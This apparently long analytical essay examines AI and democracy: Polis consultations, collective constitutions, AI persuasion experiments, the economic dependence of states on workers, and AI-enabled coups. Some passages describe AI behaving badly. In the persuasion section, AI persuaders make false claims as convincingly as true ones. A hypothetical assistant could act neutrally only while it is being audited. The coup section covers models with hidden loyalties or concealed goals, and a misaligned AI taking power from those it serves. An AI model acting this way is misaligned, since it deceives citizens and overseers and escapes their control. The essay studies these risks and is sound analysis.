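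Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It fills in missing votes with estimates and reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. It then divides the people into two to five groups. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2). It multiplies the groups' estimates, so a statement scores well only if every group tends to support it.

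For example, a city might have groups of 800 homeowners and 200 tenants. If 90% of homeowners and 10% of tenants agree with a statement, it has 74% support overall but scores about 0.09. A statement that 65% of homeowners and 70% of tenants agree with has 66% support overall and scores about 0.45. Polis would rank the second statement higher, although a simple majority vote would favour the first.

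The result depends on technical choices that few participants know about. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that the mapping method was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that the grouping method can put people in groups whose typical member is far from them. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, examines how developers, organisers and participants each influence the outcome. A statement can also win support from every group because it is vague.

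The most famous use of Polis was in Taiwan. In 2015 vTaiwan, a project run by volunteer programmers and the government, asked the public how to regulate UberX, which lets drivers carry passengers in their own cars. The organisers said on the consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客*, that they were not counting how many people held each view and that they would ask the transport ministry to respond. Participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both camps agreed with some of the same statements. One, with about 95% support, was that the government should use the dispute to make taxi companies improve their service.

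In May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus, according to Shareable. New rules let taxis be colours other than yellow and allowed "high-end" taxis booked through an app, as long as they did not charge less than existing services. These rules changed the law but did not settle whether Uber could keep operating as it was.

That dispute went through the usual channels. In December 2016, Taipei Times (2016) expected an amended law to hit Uber hard, and the company suspended its service two months later. It returned in April 2017 using rental cars. In 2019 the transport ministry proposed another rule and held an ordinary 60-day consultation, which Uber's *Service Continues* describes as ending without a fair resolution. The rule would have required the rental cars to charge by the hour and return to a garage after every trip. Uber joined the taxi programme instead, as AmCham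 Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price* (2020) explains.

vTaiwan helped create the legal category that Uber eventually accepted, but the pressure to accept it came from legislators and the ministry, and the consultation could not bind either of them. vTaiwan has since used Polis to discuss AI regulation, and *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that the discussion revealed five groups of opinion. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to suggest plans for the area's future, and Google's AI sorted their ideas. Local officials still decided which to adopt.

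### Who makes the final decision

Companies have used similar methods to ask the public how AI itself should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to consult about 1,000 Americans, who submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own version. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang and colleagues, reports that a model trained on the public's list was about as capable as one trained on the company's and showed less social bias in tests.

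The main criticism is that Anthropic controlled both the process and the use of its result. Its researchers and their partners chose the question, removed some statements, set the level of support that a principle needed, and rewrote the winning statements for training. In 2024 the company added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Its own staff wrote the much longer constitution that it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries in 2025 and changed parts of its rules for models, but it also chose which suggestions to accept, so people could inform both companies but gained no power over them.

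In another early experiment, people voted on a policy that an AI had designed. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, by Raphael Koster and colleagues (2022), describes a game in which four players received unequal numbers of coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then determined how it was divided among the players.

Suppose one player starts with 10 coins and contributes 5, while three players start with 2 coins each and contribute both. The 11 coins grow to 17.6. The researchers compared the AI's rule with three ordinary ones, which would divide the fund as follows.

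| Rule | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The AI first practised on simulated players who contributed and voted like people in earlier games, and it learned a rule that would win their votes. The rule rewarded players mostly for the fraction they contributed and gave very little to anyone who contributed less than about half. Real players then tried the AI's rule and one other rule, and voted on which to use in a final game with real money. The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against equal shares, 61% against the second rule in the table and 57% against the third.

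The game had only four players, and a rule that aims to win a majority may neglect the minority. The researchers presented the work as a way to design policies, not as an argument for government by AI. In a 2025 follow-up, Koster and colleagues trained an AI to manage a shared resource, studied what it had learned, and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. Players preferred the simpler rule. This result is more useful for a democracy because citizens can debate and amend a rule they understand, even if an AI discovered it.

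### Persuasion

Koster's AI could win votes only by offering a better rule. An AI that talks to voters can also win votes by changing what they want, and there is now good evidence that AI is better at this than people are.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A computer randomly assigned each participant an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

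The human persuaders had a strong incentive, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
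|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

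The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

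When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from human persuaders. Unlike most voters, the participants were also paid to read and reply to strangers. But an assistant that people use every day could talk to them again on the morning of the vote. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effects last.

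### What a vote still proves

Suppose a governing AI is seeking approval for the office conversion and also runs the assistant that explains the plan to residents. A vote to approve the plan would normally be good evidence that the city is governing itself, but it is weaker evidence if the assistant could have persuaded residents to approve almost anything.

For illustration, assume there is a 50% chance that residents would want the plan after a fair debate. Without the assistant, the plan passes 90% of the time if they would want it and 20% of the time if they wouldn't. A vote in favour then raises the chance that they would want it to 82% (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.2). Now suppose the assistant supports the plan in both cases and raises those pass rates to 95% and 80%. A vote in favour then raises the chance to only 54%. The vote would be almost no evidence of what residents would want, even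 if the turnout, ballot papers and count were exactly the same.

One objection is that parties, newspapers and friends have always influenced voters, and few people think this makes elections meaningless. People also need information to form opinions, and an assistant that corrects a resident's mistake about the cost of flats makes her vote a better guide to what she wants. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuades largely through information, which gives the objection some support.

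But newspapers and parties compete, while a single assistant could push every voter in the same direction. A governing AI would also seek approval for its own plans. Participants in the experiments could not tell true claims from false ones, so a resident could feel she had learned something when she had not.

The same problem affects mediators that nobody designed to persuade. The Habermas Machine selects statements that it predicts people will approve. Choosing among 16 drafts from an old model mostly means finding a fair compromise. A superintelligence could search millions of drafts and might find wording that wins approval for a plan people would reject if they understood it. Tessler and colleagues checked whether slanted statements explained the opinion changes in their assembly and found no significant link. That is reassuring about their system, but a check on a few hundred people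 could miss a small bias.

### Rival assistants, labels and audits

One protection is to give citizens assistants that argue for different sides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this by having two AI models defend opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that debate also helped people judge claims about COVID-19 better than a single AI adviser did.

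These results are promising, but the questions had correct answers, unlike the question of whether to spend money on flats or buses. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test rival AIs against each other, but they warn that a supplier could decide which positions its models will argue for, so two assistants from the same company might not be real rivals.

Disclosure has done less well in tests. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and their opinions still changed. A label may drive away people who distrust AI while doing little to protect those who stay. Telling people who controls the assistant and what its goal is might be more useful, but evidence about AI labels doesn't show whether that would work.

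A city could also limit how much an assistant writes and how quickly. In the experiments, such limits removed the AI's advantage over the best human persuaders, but the AI still persuaded people. The limits would also slow down an assistant that was giving people accurate information.

The remaining option is to audit assistants for neutrality. Parisi and colleagues showed that this is possible when they detected the shift in donations by comparing groups with and without AI. A city could randomly choose some residents to decide without the assistant and compare their votes with everyone else's. In a close vote, it would need about 1,300 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a shift of 5.5 percentage points, and about 39,000 for a shift of one point. A city of a million voters could find that many for important decisions, though residents without the assistant would still hear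 its arguments from their neighbours. A capable assistant might also recognise the audit and behave more neutrally while it lasted.

Even a perfect audit would show only that the assistant changed the result. If its users were three percentage points more likely to support the office conversion, it might have misled them, or it might have told them something true that non-users hadn't heard. Independent experts could check its claims about building costs. But they would also have to decide which true facts a neutral assistant should mention first, and homeowners and tenants might disagree about that.

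## Would an economy run by AI free rulers from their people?

Citizens who vote, with or without AI delegates, have power only if the government obeys the result. Governments obey partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI could do the work, generate the taxable income and defend the government, rulers would have less reason to grant rights or respect existing ones. This dependence argument doesn't require an AI rebellion or a coup, because the consequences to a government of ignoring its citizens might just become a little less serious each year.

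### Why elites give up power

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005), ask why a ruling elite would ever give the vote to people who will use it to tax the elite. Their answer is that the people can threaten strikes, riots and revolution. The elite can respond with force, with concessions such as aid to the poor, or by sharing power. In outline, it shares power when:

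cost of repression > cost of redistribution

People must also distrust the elite to keep redistributing if it stays in charge. Their distrust is reasonable because the threat they pose is temporary. They may fill the streets after a failed harvest, but a year later they have gone home, and the king can cancel the bread subsidy more easily than he could take back voting rights.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu and Robinson a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics, published a simple formal version. Each person can earn A in the open economy or a smaller amount, B, in the informal economy, where the elite can seize only a share θ. An elite in power takes everything people earn openly, so they work informally and keep (1 − θ)B. A revolution always succeeds, but only a share μ of the economy survives it. People revolt when:

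μA > (1 − θ)B

Suppose A is $100 a week, B is $60, and the elite can seize half of informal income. People keep $30 a week under the elite, so a revolution is worthwhile if more than 30% of the economy would survive it. An elite facing that threat gives people the vote. If the elite has enough force to ensure that only 20% would survive, it keeps power.

AI could change several of these terms. Autonomous weapons would lower μ and might stop revolutions from succeeding at all. Repression would also cost less in lost output, because machines would keep working while strikers were in prison. Surveillance could raise θ by making income harder to hide, but people would then have less to lose by revolting. If the elite could seize 90% of informal income, people would keep only $6. The cost of redistribution could rise or fall, since a very rich economy could feed everyone with a small share of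 its output, but its owners would have more for a democratic government to tax.

AI might also make promises easier to trust. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least equal to people at all decision-making tasks, and expect it to give people better ways to bind themselves to future actions. In the Academy's model, an elite that can bind itself never gives people the vote, because it can offer them a binding deal instead.

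With the numbers above, suppose the elite is 20% of the population and the two sides split the gains from a deal equally. Ordinary people would get $92.50 a week if a revolution would destroy a fifth of the economy, but only $50 if a revolution wasn't worth staging. Under democracy they would keep the full $100. An AI-enforced deal could therefore leave people fairly comfortable but without a vote. The weaker they were when they made it, the worse its terms would be for them.

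Some political scientists dispute this theory. They think the pressure for democracy came less from the poor than from newly rich groups who feared that rulers would seize their property. If they are right, the pressure in an AI economy would come from the newly rich people who own the AI, and they might seek protection only for themselves.

### A toy economy

A simple example shows how much a government's dependence on workers could fall. A country produces 100 units of output a year and taxes all income at 30%. Wages make up 60 of those units, about the share that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives for the United States over more than a century. AI then takes over most of the work, and wages fall to 5 units.

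| | Wages are 60 | Wages are 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 18 | 1.5 |
| Tax from profits | 12 | 28.5 |
| Total revenue | 30 | 30 |
| Share of revenue that workers supply | 60% | 5% |

If everyone had stopped working in the first economy, the state would have lost over half its revenue. In the second, it would lose a twentieth. These shares are the same at any tax rate, as long as wages and profits are taxed at the same rate.

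In practice governments usually tax wages more heavily than profits, and tax spending too. The example also assumes that a strike doesn't reduce profits. Today a factory stops when its workers walk out, so a general strike could cost the state nearly all 30 units. The example therefore understates how much leverage workers would lose if machines could run without them.

The example also holds output at 100, though AI would probably increase it. If output rose to 1,000, a 5% share would give workers 50 units, nearly as much as they had before, but they would still supply only 5% of the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss "relative disempowerment" and warn that prosperity could hide it.

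Soldiers don't appear in the table, but rulers have needed them as much as taxpayers. Britain gave the vote to all men over 21 in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives, so a government has to be careful how it treats the population it recruits from, a limit that an army of machines would remove.

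### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published in 2025, compares AI to oil. Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect their citizens, which is known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine think AI will have a similar effect on anyone powerful who uses it to replace people. A state builds schools, roads and fair courts partly because educated, secure citizens produce more for it to tax. Silicon Valley companies even do their engineers' laundry to compete for them. Once AI does the work, none of this spending brings a return. A state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might also fall behind a rival that didn't.

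Drago and Laine argue that an economy run by AI could keep going even if most people had no wages to spend, because companies, governments and very rich people could trade land, energy, computing power and robots among themselves. Businesses that depend on ordinary customers, such as coffee shops, would close, while power stations would do well. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

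In *You Will Eat The Bugs*, the journalist Leighton Woodhouse goes further and claims that democracy is impossible even where human labour is merely cheap. India is a clear counterexample, because it has held competitive elections for most of the time since 1952 while hundreds of millions of its workers have been very poor. But a poor country still needs its cheap workers, and they can strike, so India offers little evidence about a country that doesn't need workers at all.

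In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic, cultural and state institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people's work to function. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society that didn't need human work. As AI replaces people, both forms of influence could fade without anyone planning it. For example, politicians might start by asking an AI which laws to pass, then let it draft them, and eventually have to ask it what the law says.

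They also explain why fixing one institution can weaken another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food. But the state no longer depends on them, so it can threaten to stop the payments, and they have nothing comparable to withhold.

The two accounts differ most over who ends up with power. Drago and Laine expect humans to stay in charge of states and companies, at least for a while, and to neglect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose control too. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes how this might happen in a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and make investment decisions. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems, and competitors who refuse to do the same may go out of business. Ball denies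 that this outcome is inevitable but admits that few people can describe a convincing alternative.

Stopping a greedy elite would help a lot in Drago and Laine's version, but much less in the other, where the problem could arise even if decent people ran every company and ministry and their AI did exactly what they asked.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose power. That is doubtful, because people would probably notice losing their jobs while they still had leverage. If wages in the toy economy had fallen from 60 units to 40, workers would still supply 12 of the state's 30 units of revenue, and most police officers might still be human. Angry voters could change course then. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public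 opinion, so voters might not agree on what to do until their leverage was gone.

### A state that is too strong or too weak

The dependence argument assumes that AI strengthens the state, but Bullock and colleagues think AI could weaken it. They use Acemoglu and Robinson's 2019 idea of a "narrow corridor", in which freedom survives only while the state and society are roughly equal in power. The state must be strong enough to enforce the law, and society must be strong enough to restrain the state. A state that overpowers society is a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign, and one too weak to keep order is an "absent Leviathan".

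AI could push a country towards despotism by making it easy to enforce every rule. In 2022 Tesla had to recall its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs, a habit it had learned from human drivers. Police usually overlook rolling stops at empty junctions. A government that could detect every such offence would have grounds to punish almost anybody, and could choose to punish its critics.

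AI could instead weaken the state if citizens, companies and criminals adopted it faster than ministries did. They might hide money in structures too complex for tax officials to trace, invent convincing false identities or organise an insurgency. A state that couldn't collect taxes couldn't support the people who depended on it for an income.

Both could happen in the same country. A government might know the moment a tenant misses a rent payment and still be unable to audit the company that supplies its AI. The state would then be despotic toward its citizens but absent when they needed protection from the company.

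### Evidence from oil

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of the dependence argument, because their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income. He suggested that oil let rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for more police. Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) estimated that discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original reserves, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below trend after thirty years.

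Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so they followed individual countries over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy, but only after the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept most of the profits until many governments took over the companies in the 1970s.

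If Andersen and Ross are right, whether AI frees rulers from their people depends on who receives the money. AI profits would free a government from depending on its taxpayers only if it could collect those profits, and in many countries most of them may go to companies based in the United States or China.

Oil also seems to do less damage to countries that are already democratic. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that started out fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known example. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for over sixty years when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, is unsure how far other countries could copy Norway.

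Norway is less reassuring than it looks, because about 70% of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, much of it from taxes on Norwegians. It has never come close to the toy economy in which workers supply only 5%. Kuwait has come closer, with oil providing around 90% of government revenue. For most of the time since 1963, Kuwait has had an elected parliament that could question ministers and vote them out. But the emir suspended parliament in 2024 for up to four years, and earlier emirs had also suspended it in 1976 and 1986.

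Not all dictators with plenty of oil money neglect their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, also quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend money on their people when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion early in his reign.

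That fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory well. It is also bad news for people living under a government with advanced AI, because such a government could detect a rebellion before it began. The oil evidence moderately supports the claim that independent revenue helps dictators survive, but gives little support to the claim that it destroys established democracies. No oil state has replaced its police and civil servants with machines, so we can't infer from this evidence what would happen to a democracy that did.

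### What citizens might still have

Citizens could replace their lost wages with income from shares. If they owned half of all the capital in the toy economy, they would receive 47.5 units from it as well as 5 units in wages. This would protect their living standards better than their political power, because small shareholders can't withhold a data centre as easily as workers can withhold their labour, and the state can tax or seize it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, points out that "capital" includes factories and data centres as well as money. Citizens who had savings but no say over the machines could live comfortably without having any influence.

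Alaska's yearly dividend shows how secure such an income might be. It is popular, and it is hard to cut largely because the people who receive it can vote. The state has paid it to residents since 1982 from a fund built with oil money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised full payments.

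Wider ownership could still help democracy if it came early. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) argue that the rich have less to fear from democracy in a more equal society, so they are less likely to overthrow it. They add that redistributing assets can also stabilise dictatorships.

Elected politicians need votes whether or not the voters have jobs. Pensioners, the best example, do little paid work and cost the state a great deal, yet governments in rich democracies are wary of cutting their pensions. This is strong evidence against a crude version of the dependence argument, in which governments look after only the people whose work they need. But pensioners have working children, and today's workers expect to retire, so a government that abandoned the old would anger people it needs. Nobody has seen a democracy in which almost every voter did little paid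 work and relied on the state for income.

Democracy also tends to last. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that all 27 countries that one widely used dataset counts as democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020. Comparing only those two years would miss a dictatorship in between, such as Hitler's in Germany. The Academy attributes democracy's persistence to the parties and trade unions that grow up around it and fight to keep it. Unions would be much weaker in an economy with few workers.

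In *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) distinguish the power people have by law, such as the right to vote, from the power they have in fact, such as the ability to shut down a port. The law can protect people who have little power of their own, as it protects pensioners, but only while officials, soldiers or machines carry out what voters and courts decide.

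AI could strengthen citizens by helping them organise, encrypt their messages and check what the government tells them, but much would depend on whether everyone could afford the most powerful systems. *The Intelligence Curse* compares this to the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could afford the best weapons. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. A model that only a $100 billion data centre can run is like bronze in this comparison, and a drone that anyone can build is like iron.

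Even cheap AI wouldn't fully replace the leverage people would lose if the economy no longer needed their work. It could help a million people go on strike the same morning, but the strike would achieve little if nobody needed their labor. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, so boycotts would still have some force, but less if companies sold mostly to each other.

Labour may keep more of its value than it does in the toy economy. Bullock and colleagues mention "nostalgic" jobs, which survive because people prefer a human to do them, especially when a decision is morally serious. Drago and Laine reply that parents may want human teachers, but the state would have no incentive to fund schools. This reply seems hasty, because parents who still had votes or money could give the state a reason to fund them.

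A small group of workers can also have far more leverage than their wages suggest. Oil workers were a tiny part of Iran's labour force, but their strikes in late 1978 cut off most of the country's exports and helped bring down the Shah. The electricians and engineers who keep data centres running could have similar power until robots replaced them. They might use it mainly for themselves, but the Iranian strikers made political demands as well as asking for better pay.

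A ruler who needed no workers would still need whoever ran the AI. In the toy economy, 28.5 of the state's 30 units of revenue come from profits. If one company ran the AI behind most of those profits, its owners could threaten a shutdown as damaging as a general strike. Woodhouse compares the future to the kingdoms that followed the Roman Empire, whose kings couldn't tax their subjects directly and gave land to local strongmen who could take crops from the peasants. A modern government might have to make similar bargains with its AI suppliers. Ordinary people would benefit from this bargaining only if one side needed their support against the other.

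## Could a small group use AI to take power and keep it?

The people who control an economy's AI might stop bargaining with the government and try to replace it. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power using AI in place of human supporters. Small groups have rarely threatened stable democracies so far, because a coup needs many people to cooperate and most of them refuse.

### The people a coup needs

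On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered outside, parliamentary staff barricaded the doors, and many soldiers carried out their orders slowly. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the vote partly to the soldiers and police officers who had obeyed half-heartedly.

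*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators depend on other people to fight, carry out orders and keep the economy running. Some of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 used only a few battalions, but their plotters still had to keep the rest of the army from stepping in. Coups often succeed by looking inevitable, because officers who think the plotters have already won have little reason to resist.

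Large plots are also hard to keep secret. If each of 100 conspirators has a 1% chance of giving the plot away, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. With five conspirators, the chance is only 5%.

### How AI could replace them

Forethought describes three ways in which AI much more capable than today's could remove this protection. The most obvious is an army or civil service whose AI is loyal to whoever leads it. In one of the report's scenarios, a country in a standoff with a rival hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. If a later president orders the robots to surround parliament, they may do it, even if nobody was planning a coup when they were designed. Some soldiers in a human battalion might hesitate, but robots running the same software would probably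 all make the same choice.

It is hard to decide when robots should refuse orders. If they never refuse, they are ideal tools for a coup, but if they refuse every order they think is unlawful, they can veto the elected government's decisions. Making them corrigible, so that they accept human correction, doesn't solve the problem, because in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts disagree about who is entitled to correct them.

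AI could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks the likeliest beneficiary would be an executive at a leading AI company. Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals, but so far the deception is crude and easy to discover. Forethought leaves open whether concealment or detection will improve faster. The risk depends heavily on whether outside inspectors have AI as good as the company's, and on how many companies supply the state's AI, since one hidden loyalty could affect every system from the same developer.

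The remaining risk is that a few people get exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs may leave only one or two companies able to build it, or a government may merge them into a single project. A company's managers may also keep dangerous abilities from the public and then from most of the staff. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected companies because it was so good at finding security flaws. That was a sensible precaution against criminals, but such precautions also give some organisations abilities that everyone else lacks.

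A head of state with sole access to a superhuman AI strategist might be able to entrench himself without robots. He could use its advice to win elections, find loopholes in the constitution and prosecute his opponents for offences that his supporters also commit. Political scientists call this gradual removal of checks on a leader's power "backsliding". It seems more likely in the near future than a robot coup, because it needs less technology and because elected leaders in countries such as Venezuela have already done it with human help.

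Alignment does not remove these risks, because AI that is aligned with the plotters will help them. If the AI is secretly misaligned, it might help them take power and then take that power from them.

Forethought's report relies on reasoning and invented scenarios, since nobody has attempted a coup using AI, and it gives no overall estimate of how likely one is. Generals have reasons to oppose a robot army that answers only to the president. Forethought replies that armed forces may rush in a crisis, and that automating part of an army could be enough. The report is most convincing about what would happen after a coup. A dictator normally has to keep his fellow plotters happy, but one with loyal AI could use it to replace them.

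### Would it matter who built superintelligence first?

Some people who worry about AI make the stronger claim that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, whoever built it first and even if it were aligned. Suppose DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds it, and the head of the project decides to seize power. The AI could defeat any troops the president sent to the data centres. The head of the project could also ignore any law Congress passed, and elections might continue only because he allowed them to.

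This argument has two possible exceptions. Democracy might survive if AI improved slowly and many people had access to it, so that nobody's AI could defeat everyone else's. But the best systems need huge data centres, and sharing dangerous ones widely would make accidents and misuse more likely. Democracy might also survive if the AI refused any order that violated people's rights. That would depend on how its developers trained it, and outsiders would have to inspect the training before the developers became powerful enough to stop them.

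Critics point out that democracy survived the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 to 1949. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed it, did not take over the country, which is some evidence about how such people behave. But he could not have dropped a bomb without the air force, and a bomb cannot arrest anyone or run a ministry, whereas a superintelligence might do all of this for one person.

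A coup by a lone scientist is less likely because DARPA's staff could plausibly hand the system to the government, or the government could notice the project's progress and take control early. But either outcome would leave the president in command of an AI that nobody could resist.

The most serious objection is that several superintelligences might arrive at about the same time and keep each other in check. Leads have sometimes been short. Within about a month of Anthropic deciding to restrict Mythos, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that an OpenAI model already on general release was about as capable. But a lead could grow much faster if AI took over AI research. And if a few companies each had a superintelligence, they might prefer to make a deal with each other rather than compete.

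The claim is right that laws would not bind a person who alone commanded an irresistible AI. It is less convincing about how likely this is, since it assumes both an enormous lead and an unusually obedient organisation. It also mainly concerns the country that builds the AI. If the United States controlled the only superintelligence, the more than 95% of people who are not American would have no vote on its use, even if American democracy survived.

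### Loyal or competent subordinates

People who seize power have to worry that someone else will take it from them. In an interview with the Human Rights Foundation, the political scientist Steven Feldstein said that from the end of the Second World War until the late 1980s, autocrats most often lost power through coups by rivals inside their own regimes. The skills that help a general win wars also help in overthrowing a government, so autocrats often prefer mediocre people who depend on them. The philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that totalitarian regimes replace talented people with "crackpots and fools".

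Purges make a state work badly. Stalin's purges killed three of the Soviet army's five marshals between June 1937 and February 1939, and the army then struggled against much smaller Finland in the winter of 1939.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a ruler faces a 10% chance of a rebellion each year. A capable general would lose to one rebellion in ten but has a 5% chance each year of overthrowing the ruler. A mediocre general would lose to four in ten but has only a 1% chance each year of overthrowing him.

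| Commander | Yearly risk from rebels | Yearly risk of betrayal | Total | Average time in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable general | 1% | 5% | 6% | 17 years |
| Mediocre general | 4% | 1% | 5% | 20 years |
| Capable AI that nobody can turn against the ruler | 1% | 0% | 1% | 100 years |
| Capable AI whose engineers might betray the ruler | 1% | 3% | 4% | 25 years |

Without AI, a ruler is safer with a mediocre general than with a capable one. A perfectly loyal AI would give him a capable army and keep him in power five times as long, but most of that gain disappears if the engineers who maintain the AI can turn it against him.

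In *The AI Autocrat* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Gunitsky and Schneier argue that AI offers autocrats two ways to escape the trade-off. They can watch their subordinates more closely, for instance with software that flags changes in an official's spending or meetings. Human informants can do this too, but they have interests of their own. Autocrats can also replace their subordinates with AI. In March 2022 the editor Marina Ovsyannikova interrupted the news on Russian state television with a sign that read "Stop the war". Two years later Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state network RT, said that a growing number of its presenters were AI creations. She has also pointed out that such presenters need no salary and that the police won't search their homes.

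### Zero Trust

China has tried the first approach on its own officials. Zero Trust, a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped develop, compared records from more than 150 government databases to find signs of corruption, such as unusual property transfers or payments for land. According to a 2019 report in the South China Morning Post, it had caught about 8,700 officials since 2012 for offences including embezzlement and nepotism. Most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

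The system ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country by administrative area, and by 2019 some had switched it off. Gunitsky and Schneier attribute this to pressure from the officials it monitored, who wanted it removed because it worked too well. The South China Morning Post also reported that the system gave poor explanations for its conclusions, so human investigators still had to build each case.

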